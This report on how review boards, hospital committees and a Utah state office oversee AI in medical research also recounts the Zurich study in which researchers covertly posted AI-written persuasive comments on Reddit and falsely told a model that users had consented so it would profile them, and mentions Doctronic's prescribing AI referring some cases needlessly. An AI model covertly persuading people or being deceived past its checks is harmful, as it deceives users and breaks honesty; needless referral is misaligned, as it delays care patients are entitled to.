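To change an approved protocol, researchers submit an amendment and wait for the board's approval, unless participants face an immediate hazard. The board can let one experienced member approve minor changes, as a federal official explains in Relias Media's *OHRP Explains What to Do About Expedited Reviews*. OHRP recommends that boards describe in writing which types of change are minor, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Institutional Review Board (Cayuse Era)*.

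HHS notes that boards must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the investigators to verify that nothing material has changed. A board could use this procedure to ask a hospital's IT department which model a study had been using and since when.

Boards could once ask such questions at annual review, but most minimal-risk studies no longer have one. Riskier studies also stop having annual reviews once the researchers are only analyzing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care, as Michigan State University explains. A board that wants yearly review anyway has to document its decision.

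Without a yearly review, the board depends on researchers to recognize when they have something to report. The University of Oregon has tried to make up for this by automatically emailing them a reminder once a year (University of Oregon's *Continuing review changes*). Exempt studies, such as the one on quitting smoking, get even less follow-up, since the federal rule doesn't require researchers to submit amendments for them.

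Some ethics committees can only give advice. Over several months, University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI-written comments were by secretly posting them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. The users were not patients. A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024, as one of four studies in a larger project (Ho (2025)). It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers disclosed the experiment only afterwards and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The forum's moderators add in *META* (CMV Mod Team (2025)) that the researchers switched from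 arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee. To personalize the arguments, the researchers had one model guess each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, and falsely told it that the users had consented. The university formally warned the lead researcher but had no power to block publication, and the researchers decided not to publish. An American board could have made its advice a condition of approval and suspended the study when the researchers ignored it.

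Even a binding approval lapses when the research ends. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot is in beta testing, with several more trials finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have also founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to the public, and they say they will follow clinical standards for monitoring safety. A review board can attach conditions to each new trial, but once the company is only providing a service, no board can require anyone to keep reading the messages.

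### Which changes to a language model count

The requirement covers any change to approved research, so strictly, a team should submit even a corrected typo in a prompt (the written instructions for how a model should behave). Boards then have to decide how closely to examine each change. The federal rule doesn't define "minor", and the size of an edit to the software is a poor guide to its risk.

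A trial can become riskier without any change to the software. If Dartmouth opened Therabot's trial to people with bipolar disorder, the chatbot would be the same, but the board accepted its risks for a group that excluded them. Users would also be less safe if Therabot's staff, after a quiet month, cut back to reading conversations once a week. The board should scrutinize an amendment for either change as closely as the original application.

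Changes to prompts are harder to judge. The team in Boston adapted AMIE for the clinic largely by rewriting its prompts, without retraining Gemini. They told it to present diagnoses as possibilities and to leave treatment decisions to the doctor. Deleting a sentence or two of those instructions could produce a chatbot that tells patients which drug to take, but rewriting the greeting would hardly matter. A board should therefore ask what an edit allows the chatbot to say to patients, and treat any new kind of advice as a substantial change.

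A new model version should get at least a quick review, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. Evidence from earlier versions also no longer applies directly. The board in Boston could look at previous tests of AMIE, but those used older models. The study's protocol number begins with 2024, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so the board seems to have opened the file before the model was finished.

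How thorough the review should be depends on who would catch an error. In the Boston study a physician was watching every conversation, so the switch to Flash was probably safe enough for one board member to approve based on a few test results. If AMIE had been talking to patients unsupervised, the full board should have considered it. The exception for immediate hazards wouldn't have covered the switch, since slow replies are only an inconvenience. It would cover a team that took a chatbot offline or restored an earlier version because the chatbot had started giving dangerous advice.

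All of this assumes the researchers know about the change. A team that uses a company's model over the internet may get an updated version without noticing, much as NEDA got a different Tessa. A board can ask the team to use a fixed version if the company offers one, and to get the company to promise in writing that it will give notice before any update.

### Approving changes in advance

Developers often adjust a chatbot every few days, and a board that meets once a month can't review each change in time. Delay can also hurt patients if they keep using a worse model while a better one awaits approval. A sensible answer is for the board to approve a range of changes at the start, so that researchers need an amendment only for changes outside that range.

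Some studies already plan for changes to the chatbot. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a fall 2025 pilot that enrolled people with symptoms of depression or anxiety in three successive groups so that the developers could refine the chatbot between them. The pilot excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Anyone reviewing that plan would know that the third group would use a different chatbot from the first, and could judge whether the exclusions were strict enough for all three groups.

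For AMIE, a board could have allowed any Gemini 2.5 model that did as well as the original on a fixed set of simulated consultations, including some emergencies. The researchers would have sent the board the results and continued, so the switch to Flash would have needed no meeting. They were already using simulated patients to refine AMIE, so the test would have added little work. The permission would not have covered new user groups, new kinds of advice or reduced supervision.

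Such an arrangement works only if the limits are specific. The Zurich researchers had cited a provision that let them apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each, and they then ran a different experiment from the one the committee had considered. A fixed test also finds only the failures somebody thought to include, and developers who reuse the same cases may end up tuning the chatbot to pass them. The board could reduce both problems by having a clinician outside the team add new cases each time.

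Advance approval would not have helped with Tessa, because Cass made its change after the trial. Asking the new version how to lose weight might well have exposed the fault in minutes, but no board could require anyone to ask. NEDA could have put such a test in its contract with Cass, along with a right to refuse changes. The universities could have tried to get the same terms before they let Cass use what they had written. Either agreement would have bound Cass for as long as it ran the chatbot, but someone would have had to think of it before the trial ended and then check that Cass complied.

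## Review rules written for AI

The general rules for research don't cover model versions, error rates or who reads a chatbot's replies at night, so a few institutions have written their own rules for research with AI. The University of Washington did so in 2025 and, more unusually, widened the range of projects its board must review. The same year, the MRCT Center and WCG, a company that reviews studies for a fee, published questions that any board can use. Both documents would have helped with several of the cases described so far. But neither changes what counts as research, so neither applies to a project that a hospital correctly labels quality improvement.

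### When de-identified records count as identifiable

The University of Washington's guidance, dated August 29, 2025, applies to AI studies led by School of Medicine researchers if the studies recruit patients from UW Medicine (the university's hospital system) or use its data. Studies that recruit patients already needed review, so the guidance mainly changes the rules for studies of records.

Studies of de-identified records normally don't count as involving human subjects. The University of Washington decided that this interpretation left out of review some studies its board ought to see, since people might re-identify the patients. It announced a broader interpretation of "human subjects" in *For the Record* (2025), its newsletter for researchers.

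The exact test is in the University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025), which researchers use to decide whether they need review. De-identified data count as identifiable if all four of these conditions hold:

- A School of Medicine researcher leads the project.
- The project uses AI.
- The data come from UW Medicine. They may be images, such as head scans, from which software can reconstruct a face.
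- The data would be sensitive if someone re-identified them, meaning level 3 or 4 on the university's security scale. Health information, financial accounts, personnel records and information about illegal behavior all qualify.

The test does not apply if the data stay inside a secure UW Medicine environment, or if a certified "honest broker", an intermediary who vets data for researchers, has found a low risk of re-identification.

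The test covers sensitive records that leave the hospital's protected systems without a broker's approval, for example when a team sends patients' notes to an outside company's language model. Researchers could previously treat records as safe once the listed identifiers were removed, but now they have to keep them in those systems or get someone else to vouch for them. That seems right, given how many people researchers could identify in supposedly anonymous hospital data from Maine and Vermont.

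The test still has two gaps. It depends on the lead researcher's department, so a computer scientist could use the same records and the same model without triggering it. The exception for secure environments covers the data, but the worksheet doesn't mention models trained on it. A team could presumably train a model in a secure environment and later share it outside, even though models can memorize parts of patients' records.

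The test also covers only re-identification. England's Foresight model never left a secure environment, so a similar project in Seattle would not trigger the test. Nor would the test address the English doctors' complaint that researchers had used the records for a new purpose.

Researchers apply the test themselves, and the university advises them to keep the completed worksheet in case a journal asks for it. It is a little unclear what happens to the projects the test flags. The newsletter says they will require review, but the worksheet then tells researchers to check whether the project is exempt. If the usual exemptions for secondary research apply, some of these projects could avoid full review.

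### One stage at a time

The board reviews the development of an AI system in three stages, one at a time. To move to the next stage, the team submits a new application or an amendment.

| Stage | What the team does | May it affect patients' care? | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Builds a model and looks for patterns, mostly in old records | No | Expedited |
| Translation | Tests the model on new data, measures its errors and bias, and collects clinicians' opinions offline | No | Expedited, with advice from AI specialists |
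| Deployment | Studies the tested model in real use | Yes | More often the full board, with advice from AI specialists |

During discovery and translation, researchers may not put the model's output in patients' records or give it to anyone for use in care. NYU Langone's silent test of message drafts is a good example of translation.

Each application comes with an extra form, the University of Washington's *SUPPLEMENT Artificial Intelligence*. The April 2026 version has 26 questions. Every team answers eight of them, including questions about the model's name and version number, where the data came from, and whether a commercial tool will keep the data after the study. The rest depend on the stage, so teams answer 11 questions in total in discovery, 14 in translation and 13 in deployment. Teams that use AI only to help run a study, for instance to find participants or transcribe interviews,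 answer 12.

The deployment questions are the most useful part of the form. Researchers describe how the model could harm someone, how people can override it, and how they will monitor it. Its suggestions include naming the staff who will step in, setting error thresholds that trigger an investigation, and logging all of the model's inputs and outputs. UC San Diego's team kept no log of what its test-result assistant told patients, and a form like this might have prompted someone to ask why. But because these are only suggestions, a team can still leave out the log, and a reviewer would have to notice the omission.

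The form requires researchers to classify their model as static or adaptive. It describes static AI as following predefined rules that people can usually understand, and adaptive AI as learning from new data, often opaquely. It gives ChatGPT as an example of adaptive AI. But if a hospital uses a fixed version of a language model, that model fits neither description, because it doesn't change and nobody fully understands it. The MRCT Center's distinction between "locked" and adaptive models is better because it concerns only whether the model changes.

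The other weakness is that the deployment part has no question about the results of earlier tests. Teams that use AI for research administration must explain how it was validated, but teams about to try a model on patients are not explicitly asked for its measured error rate. The guidance does define deployment as the use of a "tested and validated" system, and a specialist would probably ask for the figures. But the error rate is the first thing a board needs to know, and a question about it would be easy to add.

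The stages also suit a hospital that trains its own model better than one that buys access to GPT-4o. When a hospital buys access, OpenAI has done most of the discovery before anyone in the hospital applies for review, which leaves the hospital team mostly writing prompts.

### What participants should learn

The guidance also lists what a consent form should contain when a study uses AI. The form should explain what the AI does, whether it will change during the study, and whether a person will check its output before it influences a decision. It should describe the risks of wrong predictions, bias and re-identification, and the safeguards against them. It should also tell participants whether anyone may share or sell their data, whether they would get part of any profit, and how far researchers can remove their data from the model if they withdraw.

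The guidance's list covers far more than the scribe company Abridge suggests clinicians tell patients. Patients at NYU Langone were much less willing to accept an AI scribe after a full explanation, so the extra detail may well put people off, but that is hardly a reason to leave it out. Most of the list will matter only in deployment studies, because the guidance expects many studies of existing records to qualify for a waiver of consent.

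### The MRCT Center's seven questions

The MRCT Center and WCG wrote their framework with a task force drawn from universities, hospitals, drug companies, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It is a voluntary tool, and it begins with seven questions for reviewers:

1. Is the activity research? If not, review "is not generally required".
2. Does it involve human participants? If not, the result is the same.
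3. What is the AI for? If it only helps to run the study, reviewers switch to a short separate checklist. If it is the thing under study, they continue.
4. What is known about the algorithm? If the protocol is vague, reviewers ask for its stage of development, its intended use and evidence that it works.
5. Has anyone analyzed the risks? If they are more than minimal, the full board must review the study.
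6. Is the research exempt?
7. If not, does it involve more than minimal risk? The answer decides between the full board and possible expedited review.

Four of these are the Common Rule's usual questions, and the framework adds the three in the middle. Their position matters because the Common Rule exempts research that fits certain categories without a separate finding about its risk. Reviewers who follow the framework instead consider risk first and send any study with more than minimal risk to the full board before asking about exemptions. That would make it harder to exempt a chatbot for distressed people as a "benign behavioral intervention".

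But review of a quality improvement project ends at the first question. It would probably have ended there for the pilots of AI-drafted replies at Stanford, UC San Diego and NYU. Reviewers would then not have reached a later question about how a model's output might influence a clinician's decisions, although that influence was the main danger in all three pilots.

De-identified records raise a similar problem at the second question. Later in the framework, the task force warns that language models make people easier to identify, and suggests that boards ask whether data are "linkable" to a person, in addition to applying the usual categories. This is good advice, but it may come too late, because a reviewer who applies the standard definition at question two will already have excluded the project from review. The University of Washington avoided this problem by changing the definition.

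For projects that stay, the framework lists questions for the same three stages. In discovery, reviewers trace where the data came from and on what terms people gave them. In translation, they check that the team has defined the model's purpose and tested it on suitable patients. In deployment, they look at who sees the output before it affects care, and whether the software is a medical device. They also decide in advance which changes to the model should send the study back to the board. Deciding this beforehand would have made clear whether AMIE's team in Boston needed approval to switch models halfway through.

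The framework's best questions are about consent. Reviewers consider how well the new use of the data matches the reasons for collecting them, which the English doctors wanted somebody to ask about Foresight. They also consider whether using AI is a reason to ask for consent even when a study qualifies for a waiver. The framework gives no model answer to either question and generally leaves each board to decide what is good enough.

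### Where the stages came from

In 2022, three years before it was abolished, the federal advisory committee on human research (SACHRP) approved two documents on AI, *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* in July and *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* in October. Some boards based their own guidance on them. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence with the IRB*, from the board at Teachers College, Columbia University's education school, discusses questions such as when the people in a dataset are human subjects. OHRP held a workshop on AI research, described in its *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), but SACHRP's advice never became regulation.

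Eto, Lifson and Vidal, who run review boards, proposed the three stages in *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper first posted in September 2024. They borrowed the idea from medical device regulation, which separates gathering evidence about a device from trying it in patients' care. Eto and Lifson then served on the task force behind the MRCT framework, and the University of Washington based its guidance largely on that framework and the white paper. Because the three documents share a source, their agreement is not independent evidence that the stages work.

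In March 2026, Eto, Miller and colleagues published a successor, *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, which extends the stages to education and social research. They also want every team to begin with a short statement of what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on its output. For the discharge-summary tool, the last part might be that no summary goes to a patient until a physician has edited and signed it. A board can then compare later amendments against the statement.

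They also recommend planning how to switch the system off when a study ends. If the hospital wants to keep using it, other governing bodies "take over all responsibility". This makes the handover explicit, unlike the one when the eating disorder chatbot Tessa passed from its trial to a charity. But the handover still depends on those bodies existing and knowing what they have taken on.

### The discharge-summary tool in Seattle

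The hypothetical tool that drafts discharge summaries illustrates what the University of Washington's rules change. Suppose UW Medicine runs the hospital and a School of Medicine researcher leads each study.

Previously, no board had to be involved when researchers tested the model on old notes without names. Now it depends mostly on where the model runs. If it runs inside the hospital's secure environment, a board still doesn't have to be involved. If the team sends the notes to an outside company, the patients count as human subjects unless an honest broker has found the risk low, and a careful broker might not find it low for notes full of incidental detail. Unless the study is exempt, it would probably get expedited review as translation research, with advice from an AI specialist and a waiver of consent. The patients still wouldn't know about the study, but someone outside the team would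 ask what the company does with their notes.

The version that keeps the names was already human subjects research. Unless it is exempt, the researchers must now also complete the AI form.

The rules change more about the review of the randomized trial. It counts as deployment, so the full board is more likely to review it, and a specialist will normally advise. Boards could already set an error rate at which the trial must stop, but the form now prompts researchers to propose one before the board meets and to explain how a doctor can reject a draft. Researchers also can't ask for approval of the old-notes test and the trial together, so the board can see how the model performed before anyone uses it on a ward.

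When the head of a ward simply switches the tool on, the board is still not involved. UW Medicine's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Setting* (2025) sends such projects to the hospital's IT department instead. The tool would need an internal review there because it writes in patients' records and uses identifiable data, unless the hospital had already approved it for this purpose. That is more review than many hospitals can guarantee, but the policy does not mention asking patients for consent.

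The new rules therefore add review where the model can't give anyone bad advice, and improve the review of trials that would have gone to the board anyway. The board's new questions make no difference to a patient on a ward that started using the tool without a trial.

### How other universities draw the line

Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* sets a much broader rule, requiring review of any research that uses AI, "regardless of human subject involvement". Most projects may turn out to be exempt, but researchers can't decide that alone. The team that tested three chatbots on questions about heart scans would have had to apply for review instead of deciding for itself that it needed no approval.

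Northeastern University introduced a form that prompts researchers to explain risks such as bias and hallucination, but it "does not change any expectations related to review" (*New Form*, 2025). At Teachers College, reviewers may ask for an extra information sheet for participants if the technology is new.

Of these institutions, only UT Southwestern gives advice that bears on the definition of research. A board that applied UT Southwestern's test for generalizable algorithms literally would review far more rollouts, but the same guidance also exempts quality improvement.

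The University of Wisconsin–Madison is moving toward less review by its board office. In the spring, it began piloting a tool that lets researchers certify for themselves that a project is not research or has no human subjects, according to its *HRPP Newsletter* (2026). The tool saves everyone time on a literature search, but when a project tests a language model on hospital notes, deciding whether it qualifies is hardest, and the tool leaves that decision to the researcher, who has the most to gain from a quick answer.

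### Do the extra questions improve review?

Before most of these rules existed, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest integrated health system in the United States, tried adding eight questions about AI to research review applications at sites including Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) describe the questions in *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*. Researchers explained whether their training data resembled the patients the tool was meant for, whether participants would know about the AI, and whether it would inform decisions, drive them under human supervision, or act alone.

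The main example is a proposed study of a blood test for lung cancer. Both the sponsor's name and the project's title included "AI", but it was unclear from the protocol whether the test used any. Reviewers sent the sponsor the new questions and learned, after several rounds of correspondence, that it had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew from that site and tried another, where the study also closed.

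Makridis and colleagues present this case as a success, and the reviewers deserve credit for continuing to ask questions. But the reviewers uncovered a vague protocol from an inexperienced sponsor, which any persistent reviewer might have found. Because the case involved no model, it can't show that the questions help a board spot a dangerous one.

The rest of the evidence is testimony. At Kansas City, reviewers had used the questions on four of seven AI studies, and one reviewer reported that the module "has helped us ask the right questions". Makridis and colleagues conclude that the module speeds up review and reduces risk, but they report no review times, no count of changed decisions and no comparison with boards that lacked the questions. They also worked for the department that designed and paid for the module. One of them, Molly Klote, later directed OHRP.

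Eto and colleagues, who have a competing framework, make much the same criticism. They add that the VA's reviewers got no criteria for judging an answer. Whether a researcher describes a system's transparency in two sentences or two pages, the reviewer still has to decide how much is enough. This is fair, but it also applies to most of the questions in the MRCT framework and on the University of Washington's form.

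Their own evidence is no stronger. They presented the stages at more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted them. A guide for orthopedic surgeons, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, calls them "an emerging gold standard". People who attended the presentations said they felt more confident about reviewing AI, but a confident reviewer can still miss a problem that an unsure one would have taken to an expert.

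A better test would be easy to run, because Eto and colleagues already used invented studies in their sessions and asked reviewers to think aloud. They could have planted faults in those studies, such as a model tested on the wrong patients or no plan for urgent messages, and given the framework to a random half of the reviewers. Comparing how many faults each half found would show whether the framework's questions help. The test would put no patients at risk, and boards could repeat it whenever they changed their forms.

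### Expertise, delay and local variation

A list of questions is useful only to the extent that board members understand the answers, and people who know the boards disagree about how much they understand. Makridis and colleagues write that boards often lack expertise in AI. In *Ethical Considerations for Validating AI Tools in Clinical Trials*, Pahlevan-Ibrekic argues that most boards have what they need, as long as the research team explains its tool properly. Both could be right, since checking that a consent form mentions AI takes much less knowledge than judging whether 200 test cases are enough.

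Boards can also get help from specialists. Cornell's chief information security officer and a liaison to the university's lawyers regularly attend board meetings, according to Report on Research Compliance (2024). They can help with data leaks and lawsuits, but they might not notice that a model underestimates chest pain. The University of Washington's AI specialists would be more likely to notice, though a board reviewing the discharge tool would also need someone who knows what happens when a blood thinner is missing from the medication list. The university doesn't promise a specialist for discovery studies, where a biased choice of training data is easiest to correct.

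Review offices also have little time to carefully read thirteen more answers for each AI study. Northeastern University's *Fall 2025 IRB Newsletter* (2025) reports that the university's office received more than 235 new applications between June and September 2025 and processed over 100 other submissions. That is about four items every working day, during what is supposed to be the quiet season.

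Researchers, by contrast, worry that extra questions and separate stages will slow them down. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* describes how late approval delays advertising, enrollment and data collection. Under the one-stage rule, a team that takes a model from first idea to trial may need three approvals, which gives it another reason to skip the trial and go through the IT department.

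Reviewing a study in stages can spread the work out instead of adding to it. A team exploring old records doesn't have to write a safety plan for a trial that may never happen, and the early stages usually need only expedited review. Good questions at the start can also save time later. The VA's reviewers needed several rounds of letters to find out that a study had no AI in it, which one clear question on the application form might have settled. A university could check whether stages save time overall by comparing approval times before and after it adopted them.

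Local variation is harder to defend, because the risk to patients is the same wherever a study takes place. The same study of de-identified notes would need an application at Marymount, might need one at the University of Washington and could go ahead elsewhere on the researcher's own judgment. Rules can also vary within one hospital, because the University of Washington doesn't require its AI form for studies that an outside board reviews, which is common in multi-site trials.

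Some variation in rules is useful while nobody knows which ones work, provided that somebody compares the results. Boards have also started to share tools. Staff from several institutions in PRIMR's *Big Data IRB Collaborative* are developing a common worksheet for deciding when reusing data for AI involves human subjects. The worksheet wouldn't be binding, but it would give boards the same starting point now that no federal committee is writing one.

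None of these improvements would extend review to the ward rollouts. Phoebe Friesen and colleagues have proposed that the need for review should depend on a project's risk and uncertainty rather than on whether it counts as research. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* reports Friesen's view that this would require a change in regulation. A hospital could still adopt the same standard for itself, much as the University of Washington interpreted the word "identifiable" more broadly. Its board would then need the time and expertise to review tools that IT departments now approve.

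## Other bodies that oversee what review boards do not

Other bodies examine some AI projects that never reach a review board. When the head of a ward switches on a tool that drafts discharge summaries, a hospital's quality improvement or AI committee may look at it. At Stanford, a faculty panel asks researchers what their work might do to people outside the study. In Utah, a state office supervises a company whose AI renews prescriptions.

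### Committees for projects that are not research

Denver Health, a public hospital system, set up its Quality Improvement Review Committee in 2018 because its staff had little practical guidance on which projects were research. At many hospitals, the project's leader makes that decision using a checklist. Denver Health's committee instead reads the application and approves the project as quality improvement, asks for more information, or refers it to the Colorado Multiple Institutional Review Board, which Denver Health shares with the University of Colorado and other hospitals.

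Hasnain‐Wynia, Everhart and colleagues (2025), in *From ethical guidance to practice*, report that the committee handled 379 submissions in seven years, about one a week. It approved 78 percent as quality improvement and referred 8 percent to the review board. The other 13 percent needed clarification or were withdrawn. About 30 projects therefore went to a review board because someone other than the project's leader had read the plan, whereas under self-certification their leaders would have had to refer themselves. The figures cover only the committee's decisions, not whether any patient was safer as a result.

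The committee's main power is to withhold the label. No federal rule backs the committee, so the hospital's leadership decides how much authority it has over a project that has already started, and the hospital does not have to appoint outside members.

Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center has a similar Quality Improvement Review Board. Denison, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call it effective and efficient in *The Quality Improvement Review Board*. The university's policy gives teams a practical reason to apply, since journals generally want proof of formal review and the board's approval provides it. A team that doesn't plan to publish has less to gain from applying, and this may well be true of a ward that just wants to start using a new tool.

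Oversight also requires more than classifying projects correctly. UC San Diego had a committee of this kind, and it probably classified the pilot of AI-drafted replies correctly, but nobody in that pilot measured harm to patients.

### Hospital AI committees

A hospital AI committee starts from the tool, so it doesn't matter whether anyone calls the project research. Duke's is among the best documented. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. Duke's health system and medical school run it together, with clinicians, statisticians and data scientists among the reviewers. Each tool goes through four stages:

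1. The team develops the model.
2. The model runs silently on current patients, and no clinician sees its output.
3. Some clinicians use it while the team measures whether it helps.
4. The hospital puts it into general use and keeps monitoring it.

A tool needs the committee's approval to move from one stage to the next, so the committee can hold back a product the hospital has already paid for. The committee was managing 52 models by the time the article appeared, but the article does not compare patients' outcomes before and after the committee was formed.

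Stanford Health Care's data science team assesses tools before the hospital adopts them. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Standing on FURM Ground* (FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable models). The team looks for conflicts between what the tool does and what patients and clinicians want from it, projects its costs, and plans the monitoring. It also simulates whether the tool would be useful given the staff available, which a review board would rarely consider. If a model correctly flags 50 patients a day and the only nurse who can respond has time for 10, most of the flags go unanswered.

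Two of the first six tools the team assessed had moved on to planning and implementation when the article was written. Some of the other four may have been waiting rather than rejected. The team advises the hospital's managers, who make the decisions.

Both methods were developed for models that produce a number, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, which the hospital can later compare with what happened. A drafted reply or a discharge summary has no single right answer, so clinicians have to spend time reading a sample of them every month for as long as the tool runs.

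Duke and Stanford are also unusual. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey in which 65 percent of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had checked for bias.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, tried to spread the practice in September 2025. Its guidance, written with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, recommends that every hospital have a formal structure for governing AI, test tools locally, monitor them and report safety incidents confidentially. It also recommends telling patients when AI directly affects their care and, where relevant, getting their consent. These recommendations are voluntary, but hospitals would find them hard to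 ignore if the Joint Commission made them accreditation standards, because Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for payment.

### Harm to people outside the study

Neither kind of hospital committee has much reason to consider patients elsewhere, and review boards are told not to consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. Critics think this leaves out the harms that matter most with AI.

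The standard example is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that it used predicted costs as a measure of need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. If researchers had brought the program to a review board as a study of old records, the people in those records would have faced almost no risk. The harm would have come later, to other patients, after hospitals bought the program.

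The rule also treats benefits and harms to future patients unequally. When a board decides whether a study's risks are reasonable, it may count the importance of the knowledge the study will produce, which mostly benefits future patients, but not the long-range harm that knowledge does to them.

The usual reason given for the clause is that boards would otherwise block research because they disliked where it might lead. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) found evidence for this in *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research*. They sent 157 university boards invented proposals that treated subjects in similar ways but differed in political sensitivity. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals, mainly because of the possible political impact of the findings. The clause was already in force at the time. Without it, board members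 who feared the answer might reject a study of whether an AI tool lets hospitals manage with fewer nurses.

Another reason to keep the clause is the limit of a board's competence. A board can estimate what a tool might do to 400 patients on six wards, but predicting what hospitals across the country will do with it in five years takes a different skill. If a board blocked a study because of a wrong prediction, a useful treatment could go untested and patients could miss out on it.

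Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tries to deal with wider harms without giving review boards a new veto. Researchers applying to participating grant programs write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society or to particular groups, and what they will do about those risks. A faculty panel from several disciplines reads the statement and can send it back with questions. Researchers receive the funding only after they complete the process.

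*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year of work with a large AI grant program at the university. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to include relevant people in the research plan, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. All 26 researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent felt it had influenced the design of their project. This is encouraging, but researchers whose funding depends on a process have some reason to rate it favorably. With so few responses, the true share who felt influenced could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. Nobody could yet know whether the changes prevented any harm.

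The panel's power is greatest before the university releases the money and fades quickly afterwards. It reviews only people who want those grants, so it does not review software that a hospital buys from its record vendor. Still, asking for a plan seems better than asking for a forecast, because a panel that is unsure whether a model will be widely used can still get its builders to check it on the groups it would hurt if it were.

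Review boards can do a little of this under the present clause. Patients in a trial are subjects, so a board can require the researchers to report the tool's errors separately for groups such as patients who don't speak English. That protects people in the trial, and the next hospital to use the tool would incidentally learn about those errors.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend state rules for a company while it tests a product. Under the statute, the office also makes rules on what companies must disclose to consumers and reports every year to a legislative committee. The best-known test is of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it in January 2026 as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI legally take part in such decisions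 (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*).

A patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and overdue lab tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, labeled as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

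The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces the doctors' role in three phases. Utah has since used a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne creams:

| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One | A doctor approves every renewal before it is sent, for the first 250 patients. | A doctor approves every prescription, for 100 patients. |
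| Two | A doctor reviews every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients. | A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day, for 500 patients. |
| Three | Doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. | Doctors review a sample every week. |

Doctronic's patients get more notice than those in most of the hospital projects. Before the software discusses a renewal, it must tell them that it is an AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. They must acknowledge this and consent to take part, and they can ask for a human doctor at any point.

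Each month Doctronic reports how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report bad outcomes of which it "becomes aware". This duty is weak because the plan doesn't require anyone to phone patients afterwards. In Nairobi, such calls revealed many more serious events than staff had reported.

Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the office's power to stop the pilot is broader than a review board's. The contract is vague about when the office should use that power. It lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors and the AI agree, but sets no figure for any of them, so it is unclear whether 91 percent agreement would pass.

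#### What the first results show

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewing prescriptions in 72 percent of cases over the first five months. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, a figure the state published in May, and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9 percent. The AI passed the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been overly cautious in about three in ten of those cases.

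Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that at least one of the two approved in 97 percent of cases. That figure overstates how well the AI did, because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases and so could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss something the AI had failed to ask about.

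If the 97 percent figure is accurate, neither doctor would approve 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommends. In phase one, a doctor can stop those 30. In phase three, they would go to the pharmacy, and a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent would catch two or three. Most of the 30 would probably be harmless, since a late blood test rarely hurts anyone within 90 days. But monthly sampling can only estimate the error rate, so it would not protect a patient whose kidneys had started to fail.

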